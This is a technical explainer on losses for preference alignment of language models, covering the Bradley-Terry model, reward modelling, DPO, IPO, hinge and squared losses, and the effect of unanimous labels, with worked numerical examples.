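# Ranking losses for preference alignment: the Bradley-Terry model, listwise losses and ensembles of rankers

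## Preference data, reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to fit judgements about which of its answers is better. Most of these judgements are comparisons in which a person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training a network requires numbers, so each method needs a rule for converting these choices into scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. People have since used it to rank chess players, sports teams and consumer products.

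Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model, including other penalties for wrongly ordered pairs, losses on whole rankings, losses that use only the order, and ensembles of scorers. Most of them keep only part of the model, so it helps to understand its assumptions first.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

A *response* is one candidate answer to a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to train on comparisons between responses, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. That model then writes two responses to each of many prompts, annotators mark the one they prefer, and developers use these labels to fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns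 a single number, the score. In the final phase, developers train the language model to write responses that score highly. The model being trained is called the *policy*, since what matters about it is the probability it gives to each possible response. Anthropic's widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label for the better one.

The reward model is usually a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a number. Lambert describes this design in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a book on RLHF. The same network scores both responses of a pair. Developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

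The final phase has a brake on it. A reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and a policy that chases the score without limit drifts away from such text. So developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi$, $r$ is the score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first phase. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

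### The formula, its loss and its gradient

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another for the same prompt:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and its only input is the *score gap*, the score of one response minus the score of the other. If responses A, B and C to one prompt have scores 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts that 73% of annotators prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 88% prefer A to C.

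Fitting runs this backwards. The preferences are on record, the scores are unknown, and developers look for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. In practice they minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset. For a single comparison with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log\big(1+e^{-\Delta}\big), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

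The two expressions are the same function, and Lambert notes that both turn up in the RLHF literature. The derivative of the loss with respect to the preferred response's score is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, and for the rejected response it has the opposite sign. Each comparison therefore pushes the winner up and the loser down, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome. With the example scores:

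| Pair | Gap | Predicted share for the higher-scored response | Loss and push if the annotator agrees | Loss and push if the annotator disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31, push 0.27 | 1.31, push 0.73 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31, push 0.27 | 1.31, push 0.73 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13, push 0.12 | 2.13, push 0.88 |

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 73 choose A. The Bradley-Terry loss is minimized when the predicted share preferring A equals the observed share, which happens when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. At that gap, the 73 votes for A contribute a total gradient of 73 × 0.27 ≈ 19.7 toward widening the gap, and the 27 votes for B contribute 27 × 0.73 ≈ 19.7 toward narrowing it. The fitted scores therefore show both which option more annotators preferred and, through the size of the gap, what share of them agreed.

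This happens because of the logarithm. Lambert remarks that maximising the average probability of the recorded preferences is a different problem from maximising their average log-probability. In the example, if the model predicts a share $p$ for A, the average probability of the verdicts is $0.73p + 0.27(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1$. Fitting to that objective would therefore push the scores of A and B infinitely far apart, as if all the verdicts had favoured A rather than 73% of them.

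### A reward model hidden in the policy

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the penalised objective above and asks which policy would maximise it exactly. With some rearrangement the objective becomes a constant minus the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, and since that divergence is zero only when the two coincide, the best policy is

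$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words: start from the reference model and multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. $Z(x)$ is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, and this had kept the formula from being much use. But one can solve it for the score instead:

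$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term now depends on the prompt and on nothing else. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

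The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the reward gap $\Delta$ between the two responses. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ in this gap with the policy being trained, $\pi$, and minimizes the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ directly on the preference pairs, without sampling from the policy during training. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the *implicit reward*, which measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does.

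At $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, a score gap of 1 between responses A and B corresponds to a difference of 10 in their log-probability ratios. To produce this gap, the policy must raise the odds of A against B by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the reference model. The probability of a long response is a product of hundreds of token probabilities, so small changes to many of them can produce a factor of this size.

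The gradient has the same form as before. Training raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to $\beta$ times the probability of the wrong order under the implicit rewards. In practice, training without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent as wide a class of rewards as a separate reward model, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Every reward function then differs from some policy's implicit reward only by a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. Both methods assume that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that model's flaws also affect ordinary DPO. The proof covers only what each method can represent, and two methods with the same optimum may still produce different policies after finite training.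 With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a policy that the same group trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Why the logistic function

The standard explanation for the shape of the Bradley-Terry probability curve treats a choice as a noisy measurement. The annotator perceives each response with a utility equal to its score plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher perceived utility. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out, the error term allows a person to answer differently when shown the same pair again. The shape of the curve depends on the distribution of the errors.

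The Bradley-Terry model follows if the errors are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed, bell-shaped distribution with $P(\xi \le g) = \exp(-e^{-g})$. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sketches a short derivation using waiting times. If $\xi$ has a Gumbel distribution, then $e^{-\xi}$ has an exponential distribution with rate 1, the distribution of the waiting time for a random event such as a radioactive decay. If response $j$ has perceived utility $r_j + \xi_j$, then $e^{-(r_j+\xi_j)}$ is a waiting time with rate $e^{r_j}$, and the response with the highest perceived utility has the shortest waiting time. Between two responses, response 1 has the shorter waiting time with probability $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Equivalently, the difference between two independent Gumbel errors of the same scale follows a logistic distribution.

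An older model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, uses Gaussian errors instead. The difference between two Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so the probability of preferring A to B is $\Phi$ of the gap, suitably scaled, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Which model is more natural depends on what we assume about perception. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh that if a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, the errors are Gaussian and Thurstone's model follows, while if it is the largest of them, the errors follow one of the extreme-value distributions, of which the Gumbel is the best known, and the Bradley-Terry model follows. Probably neither assumption fits a person comparing two chatbot answers.

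The choice between the logistic and Gaussian versions matters little for close pairs. A Gaussian version scaled to give the same 73% at a gap of 1 predicts 89% for A over C, compared with 88% for the logistic version, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of annotators. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) finds "very little practical difference" between the two families. They differ more when the gap is large. At a gap of 5, the logistic version expects the worse response to win about 7 comparisons out of 1,000, and the Gaussian version about 1. A single surprising label therefore affects a Gaussian fit far more strongly, which is a reason to prefer the logistic version when some labels are mistakes.

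### What the model takes for granted about annotators

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that the well-known RLHF papers adopted the Bradley-Terry formula without working out what it assumes about annotators. The paper derives the formula from three assumptions. First, every response has a true score for its prompt, which is the same for every reader. Second, each annotator is perfectly consistent. An annotator adds a personal bias to the true score of each response and picks the response with the larger sum, so all the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. Third, the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows the standard logistic distribution, for every prompt and every pair of responses.

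The bias differences between three responses A, B and C can all be logistic at once. This happens if the biases towards single responses are independent Gumbel variables of equal scale. The difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. The sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic, but Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences are not independent, because both include B's bias.

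The same formula also follows if annotators share one view but waver from one reading to the next. The noise term in *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), a study of how to draw samples from people's judgements, represents both variation within a person and differences between people. One judgement per pair is not enough to separate the two. If the 27% who chose B wavered, they made errors, and asking more people brings the average closer to the view they all share. If they have different tastes, they made no error, and the score summarises a vote. The reward model fitted to the labels is the same in both cases, and so is the policy trained on it.

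Of the three assumptions, the one about biases is the easiest to doubt. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, interprets it through survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. The Bradley-Terry model requires the hazard rates of two responses, their chances of an event in the next instant, to have a constant ratio at every level of utility. This means the two utility distributions never cross, so one response is better than the other throughout. The assumption fails when some readers rate one response at the top of the scale and others rate it at the bottom, while everybody finds the alternative acceptable. Nagpal concludes that the fitted model will probably misjudge preferences on polarising topics. The argument is algebraic, without experiments, and the size of the error depends on how annotators disagree.

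### Four consequences

The Bradley-Terry model implies that majority preferences are transitive. If most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C. The model also determines the size of that last majority, because the odds multiply. Odds of 2.7 to 1 for A over B and for B over C give 7.4 to 1 for A over C, which is the 88% in the example. If 73% of annotators preferred A to B, 73% preferred B to C and only 60% preferred A to C, their majority preferences would be transitive but would still contradict the model. Cycles, in which most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, also contradict it.

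The model uses the same logistic distribution of biases for every prompt, so the scores also reflect how hard a comparison is and how much people disagree about it. If a second prompt has a response that is as much better than its rival as A is than B, but the difference is harder to see, perhaps only 62% of annotators choose it. The fitted gap is then 0.5 instead of 1, and the policy that maximises the penalised objective shifts its log-odds half as far on that prompt, as if the difference in quality were half as large. Some models relax this assumption. For example, *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) multiplies the gap by an accuracy factor for each annotator, which requires a record of who labelled what.

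*Independence from the other responses on offer.* The odds of an annotator choosing A over B depend only on the scores of A and B, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. When all three example responses are offered at once, the model predicts shares of 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C, so A still leads B by 2.7 to 1. Adding a close paraphrase of A, also with score 2, cuts B's predicted share from 24% to 15% and C's from 9% to 5%, although one would expect the paraphrase to take its share only from A. This happens because the model treats the noise on A and its paraphrase as independent, when anyone who likes one will like the other. With Gaussian errors the property no longer holds strictly, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes, but there is no longer a simple formula for choices among several options.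 *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that the assumption can reward responses that conflict with what people prefer, but that the flaw is not pronounced in the common case, where developers fit a reward model to pairs and then tune the policy to it. The flaw matters more when annotators choose from longer lists.

Adding the same number to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 predict the same preferences as scores of 102, 101 and 100. The number added can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such shifts change neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that maximises the penalised objective. The shifts do change how raw scores compare across prompts, so a response that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a response to another prompt that scores 1, unless something other than same-prompt comparisons ties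 the two scales together. Developers commonly shift the scores to average zero, but this is a convention and adds no information.

### From tournaments to single comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model works best in competitions with few players and many matches, where statisticians first applied it. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two language models' answers, is a modern example. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairings requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $N\log N$, and the Arena has far more than enough.

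In the preference data used for reward modelling, each response is compared only once, with one other response, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons. If each response had its own free score, the fit would be useless. With only one verdict per pair, widening the gap between the two scores always reduces the loss, so the best estimate of the gap is infinite. The model also could not score responses outside the data, which is the purpose of a reward model.

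The method works because the network computes each response's score from features of the text, instead of fitting a separate score for each response. A comparison between two responses therefore also changes the scores of every other response with similar features. Sports analysts similarly predict how a new team will do from its line-up and funding. In the simplest version, which Springall proposed in 1973, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The only unknowns are the weights, however many responses there are. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and the hand-picked features with an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text.

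Sun and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for this setting. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones, and over most of the embedding space its predicted score gaps approach the true gaps. The theorem assumes that the embedding is given in advance and contains everything the true score depends on, and that the true score varies smoothly with the embedding. It also assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that they seldom face pairs with a nearly certain outcome. Finally, the network must be deep and wide enough, with bounded and sparse weights, and training must get close to the best possible fit.

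How much comfort is this for a real dataset? The bound on the error shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ roughly as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s+d}}$$

where $s$ measures the smoothness of the true score, $\alpha$ (at most 1) how rare near-certain pairs are, and $d$ is the dimension of the embedding. With $s = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and a thousand dimensions, which is modest for a language model, the exponent is about −0.004. A thousand times more data would shrink this factor by less than 3%, and the bound also contains logarithmic terms that grow. So the theorem establishes that the method aims at the right target. It does not explain why a few tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice. The likelier explanation is that a good embedding already lays out quality along a few simple directions, and the smoothness condition captures only part of that.

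Sun and colleagues also conclude from this analysis that comparisons should be between responses relatively close in score. Recovering a score gap from a probability requires inverting the logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends, so a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 causes a large error in the gap. For A and B, an error that turns 0.731 into 0.736 moves the estimated gap from 1.00 to 1.03. For a pair with a true probability of 0.993, an error of the same size, to 0.998, moves the gap from 5.0 to 6.2. However, annotators make the fewest mistakes on pairs that are far apart, where the labels are reliable about which response is better but give very little information about the size of the gap.

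### Four meanings of a faithful fit

Researchers use four measures of how faithfully a method represents preferences, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. Whether another loss is more faithful than the Bradley-Terry fit therefore depends on the measure.

The most common metric is *order accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. It is easy to misread because the labels are noisy. If annotators compare A, B and C with the probabilities in the example, and each pair appears equally often, even the true scores agree with only 78% of the verdicts. A reward model that reaches 78% on such data is already as accurate as can be expected, and one that reaches 85% on a small test set owes the excess to chance.

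*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and the shares of people who actually choose each response. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 have the same order accuracy as 2, 1 and 0 but are badly calibrated, since they imply that nearly everyone prefers A to B when a quarter of annotators disagree. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model can do without calibration, because a correct order is enough to pick the best of several responses. This is true for picking a response but not for the penalised objective, where the best policy weights each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect on that policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten, which a developer can correct by tuning $\beta$. Stretching the scores unevenly, for example from 2, 1, 0 to 4, 1, 0, keeps the order but changes the policy in a way that no choice of $\beta$ can undo.

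Neither of these measures compares the model with the true scores, which are unknown when the annotators are human. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true scores and can test for *recovery of a known reward*. Sun and colleagues treat an existing reward model's scores as the true ones, generate noisy labels from them, and fit new reward models to the labels. They then use each new model to choose the best of 500 responses and grade the chosen response by its true score. Rafailov and colleagues did something similar with film reviews and a sentiment classifier. The weakness of such tests is the simulated annotator. Sun and colleagues make the probability of a correct label a logistic function of the gap between the true scores, so their annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model by construction, and the results cannot show how the fit behaves when human annotators depart from that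 model.

The last measure is the *quality of the policy* trained on the fit, usually reported as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a reference response. This is what developers ultimately care about, but it is also the measure least directly tied to the preferences, because it depends on the optimiser, the reference model and the sampling temperature as well as the loss. It also depends on the judge. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, human judges preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figure was 54% when the instructions asked it to consider conciseness and 47%, which favours PPO, when they did not.

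## Other losses on pairs: hinge, squared and classification losses

The Bradley-Terry loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one, and it grows as the gap shrinks and then reverses. Many other functions behave this way. Predicting which of two responses won is a binary classification problem, and statisticians have many losses for those. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that three well-known methods for aligning language models each correspond to one of these losses.

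### The general pairwise loss

The common form is a function of the score gap $\Delta$ alone:

$$L = f(\Delta)$$

The function $f$ has to slope downwards at a gap of zero, so that training starts by moving the winner above the loser. To train a policy directly, one replaces the gap with the gap in implicit rewards, as DPO does:

$$\Delta = \beta\rho, \qquad \rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

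Tang and colleagues prove that this substitution works for any $f$. The policy with the lowest loss also maximises the penalised objective for a reward model fitted with the same $f$. We can therefore work out how a loss affects the policy from how it affects the scores.

The most obvious candidate for $f$ is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrongly ordered pair and 0 otherwise. Its average is the error rate, which is one minus the order accuracy. Gradient descent can't minimize this loss because it is flat everywhere except at zero, so the losses used in practice replace it with functions that have a slope.

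The *hinge loss*, $\max(0, 1-\Delta)$, comes from support vector machines. It falls linearly until the gap reaches a margin of 1 and is zero beyond that. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used it in *SLiC-HF* (2023) to train summarisation models on human preferences, under the name sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). Their version compares the policy's raw log-probabilities, without a reference model, and adds a second term that rewards the policy for reproducing good summaries, which keeps it near its starting point. The version with $\rho$, which Tang and colleagues study, comes from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023).

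The *squared loss*, $(\Delta-1)^2$, is zero only at a gap of exactly 1. It penalises a gap of 2 as much as a gap of 0. Identity preference optimization (IPO), derived below, uses this loss.

### What each loss estimates

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer one response to another, and the dataset contains many of their verdicts. The average loss is then

$$p\,f(\Delta) + (1-p)\,f(-\Delta)$$

and the fitted gap is whatever minimises it. For the logistic loss the answer is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of the preference. For the squared loss it is $2p-1$, the majority's lead over the minority. For the hinge loss, the average between gaps of −1 and 1 is $1-(2p-1)\Delta$, a straight line that falls as long as there is any majority at all. Beyond a gap of 1 the majority's loss is zero and the minority's keeps growing, so the minimum is at 1 whatever the size of the majority.

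| Loss | $f(\Delta)$ | Used in | Gap at 60% | Gap at 80% | Gap at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ | Bradley-Terry reward models, DPO | 0.41 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Squared | $(\Delta-1)^2$ | IPO | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-\Delta)$ | SLiC | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Exponential | $e^{-\Delta}$ | AdaBoost | 0.20 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Truncated squared | $\max(0,1-\Delta)^2$ | classification | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 or more |
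| Savage | $1/(1+e^{\Delta})^2$ | classification | 0.41 | 1.39 | infinite |

The last three had no counterpart in preference alignment when Tang and colleagues listed them. The Savage loss has the same minimum as the logistic loss but levels off at 1 for badly misordered pairs, which limits the damage from randomly flipped labels.

All of these except the hinge loss keep the strength of a preference. The share can be recovered from the gap as $\sigma(\Delta)$ for the logistic loss and $(1+\Delta)/2$ for the squared loss. A hinge gap of 1 could mean 51% or 99%, and if two voters in a hundred change sides, from 51–49 to 49–51, the best gap jumps from 1 to −1. Hinge gaps vary in a trained network because it can't reach the margin on every pair, but this variation is not an estimate of the share. Developers who have another measure of strength can add it to the loss. DPO with an offset, one of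 the methods that *AMaPO* (2025) reviews, uses the scores of an external reward model to set a separate margin for each pair.

These differences also affect the policy. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and $\beta = 1$. If 60% of people prefer the first response, the trained policy gives it a probability of 60% with the logistic loss, 55% with the squared loss and 73% with the hinge loss. If 80% prefer it, the probabilities are 80%, 65% and 73%.

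### IPO and the average chance of winning

With only two responses the squared loss looks like a compressed version of the Bradley-Terry fit. With more than two, it estimates something different. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from an objective that has no scores in it, only preference probabilities:

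$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $y'$ is a rival response drawn from the distribution $\mu$ that produced the dataset, $\tau$ is the penalty strength (called $\beta$ above), and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. With the log-odds, raising a response's chance of beating a rival from 98% to 98.7% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO instead sets $\Psi(q)=q$, so every percentage point counts the same and the policy maximises its chance of winning minus the penalty.

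Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that a squared loss on pairs has the same optimum:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ the target is 1, as in the table. In general the best $\rho$ for a single pair is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$.

In an example with three responses, A, B and C have true Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, and all pairs are equally common. At $\tau = 0.5$, fitting the squared loss to each pair separately gives gaps of 0.46 for A over B, 0.46 for B over C and 0.76 for A over C. No three scores can produce these gaps, because the first two add up to 0.92. Fitting all the pairs together gives gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.82. Each gap is the difference between two responses' average chances of beating a response drawn at random from the three, divided by $\tau$. These chances are 70% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C, counting a response drawn against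 itself as half a win.

The main attraction of IPO is that this average exists whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. However, the scores depend on which rivals each response is compared with. Removing C from the data raises the gap between A and B from 0.41 to 0.46, even though the preferences between A and B are unchanged. The Bradley-Terry gap would stay at 1. The choice of rivals is therefore part of IPO's objective. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO with rivals drawn from the reference model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to compare sampling strategies because IPO's best policy is an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling and the reference model.

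Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also report a case where IPO and DPO favour different responses. Of four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. At $\tau=0.1$ IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first, which they attribute to the 99% win rate. But if all pairs are equally common, an exact logistic fit makes each response's predicted total of wins equal to its actual total, and so ranks the responses by total wins. The fourth response's total is 2.25 out of 3 and the first's is 1.49, so an exact fit would also put the fourth first. The difference therefore probably came from uneven sampling or from the training run.

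### Unanimous labels

When every label for a pair agrees, no dissenting vote pushes back and the best logistic gap is infinite.

For DPO this undermines the penalty that is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model. The policy's log-odds differ from the reference model's by $\Delta/\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ halves the difference if $\Delta$ is finite. If $\Delta$ is infinite, the difference is infinite for every $\beta$, and the rejected response has probability zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work this out for two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, where everyone prefers the first. At the optimum, DPO gives the first response a probability of 100% at any penalty strength, while IPO gives it $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$.

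Unanimous labels are common in preference datasets, even though real unanimity among people may be rare. If 80% of people prefer a response, five annotators will all choose it about a third of the time. Most pairs receive only one label, which is unanimous by definition.

The standard method works as well as it does partly because its separate reward model computes scores from shared features, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gap between the scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that developers regularise reward models and in practice underfit them, so the scores that reach the final phase are finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO skips the reward model and loses this accidental protection. It fits the labels with a whole language model, which probably has enough capacity to treat many pairs as isolated cases.

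Stopping early restores some of the protection. The gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which shrinks almost exponentially as the gap widens. If the gap is the only parameter and starts at zero, small gradient steps take it to about 2.2 after 10 units of training time, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. The gap is therefore still finite when training stops, and $\beta$ matters again. But the number of training steps then also affects the strength of the penalty, less transparently than $\beta$ does.

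One can also add a penalty on large gaps, such as $0.05\,\Delta^2$ per comparison. This reduces the gap for a unanimous pair from infinity to 1.6, but it also shrinks the gap for a pair with an 80% majority from 1.39 to 0.90, so the fit is no longer calibrated where it had been accurate.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a toy problem with three responses, using a dataset in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A at every penalty strength they tried. At $\tau = 1$, IPO's optimal policy gives A 45%, B 32% and C 23%. They also observe that DPO pushes the probability of a response that never wins towards zero. If each response appears only once in the data, this applies to every rejected response. The policy in these tests was three adjustable numbers, without the shared features that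 constrain a real network. They left experiments on language models to later work.

### The pull towards the reference model

Tang and colleagues explain the pull by expanding the loss around the starting point, where the policy equals the reference model and $\rho = 0$:

$$f(\beta\rho) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

Since $f'(0)$ is negative, the linear term rewards the policy for favouring the preferred response, while the quadratic term penalises movement in either direction. The strength of the quadratic term relative to the linear term is $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which is 1 for the squared loss and 1/2 for the logistic loss, so in its first steps DPO behaves like IPO with half the $\beta$. As the gap between the two responses grows, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep widening it, but with a shrinking gradient. The hinge and truncated squared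 losses have zero gradient beyond the margin, and the gradient of the squared loss reverses there and narrows the gap.

When Tang and colleagues compared all six losses on a summarisation task, the choice of loss made little difference once $\beta$ was tuned for each. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel a summarisation dataset, then trained small T5 models on it with each loss and a range of $\beta$. For every loss, the win rate according to the large model first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar distances, but the best $\beta$ was about 1 for the two squared losses and closer to 10 for most of the others.

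None of these losses fully replaces the KL penalty. KL is an average over the policy's own responses, while the quadratic term is an average over the pairs in the dataset. The quadratic term also constrains only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both DPO and IPO keep this ratio near the reference model's, but not the probability of either response. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an extreme case in which the data cover only two of three responses. Every policy with the right ratio between those two is then optimal, however much probability it gives to the third. Zhao and colleagues may have run into this problem when they trained directly on labelled summaries by other models. Their loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. They suspected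 that the training summaries were too unlike their own model's.

Setting a target relative to the reference model can also leave the policy with the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair while the rejected response is still more probable under the policy. At $\tau = 0.1$, the target multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the preferred response by $e^5$, about 150. If the rejected response is 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one under the reference model, it is still nearly 7 times as probable under a perfectly trained policy. Zhao and colleagues' original hinge loss avoids this problem because it reaches zero only when the policy itself makes the preferred response more probable.

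### Order consistency and plain classifiers

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need to be calibrated. They require only *order consistency*, a weaker condition under which the learned scores must rank responses as the true scores do. Any increasing transformation of the true score meets this condition.

Their theorem in support of this is weak, because it guarantees a nearly correct order only if the learned order agrees with nearly all of the noisy labels. For example, if a model matches 99.75% of the labels, the theorem guarantees that no more than 75% of the order is correct, and in the A, B and C example even the true scores match only 78% of the labels. Tang and colleagues cite a more helpful classical result. If $f$ is convex and differentiable with a negative slope at zero, the best prediction for each pair has the same sign as the majority preference, however noisy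 the labels. This result applies to a model that makes an unconstrained prediction for each pair, and Tang and colleagues only conjecture that it also holds when the predictions are differences between scores.

If order is all that matters, one can drop the pairs as well. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, one response with the label "won" and one with the label "lost", and train an ordinary classifier on them. The classifier's output before the logistic function, its logit $s(y)$, serves as the score. With the logistic loss, one comparison contributes

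$$\log\big(1+e^{-s(y_w)}\big) + \log\big(1+e^{s(y_l)}\big)$$

This loss is always larger than the Bradley-Terry loss for the same scores, because $(1+a)(1+b) > 1+ab$ for positive $a$ and $b$. Lowering it therefore lowers an upper bound on the Bradley-Terry loss. The practical benefit is that any off-the-shelf classifier can be used, including decision trees. Sun and colleagues compare the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs.

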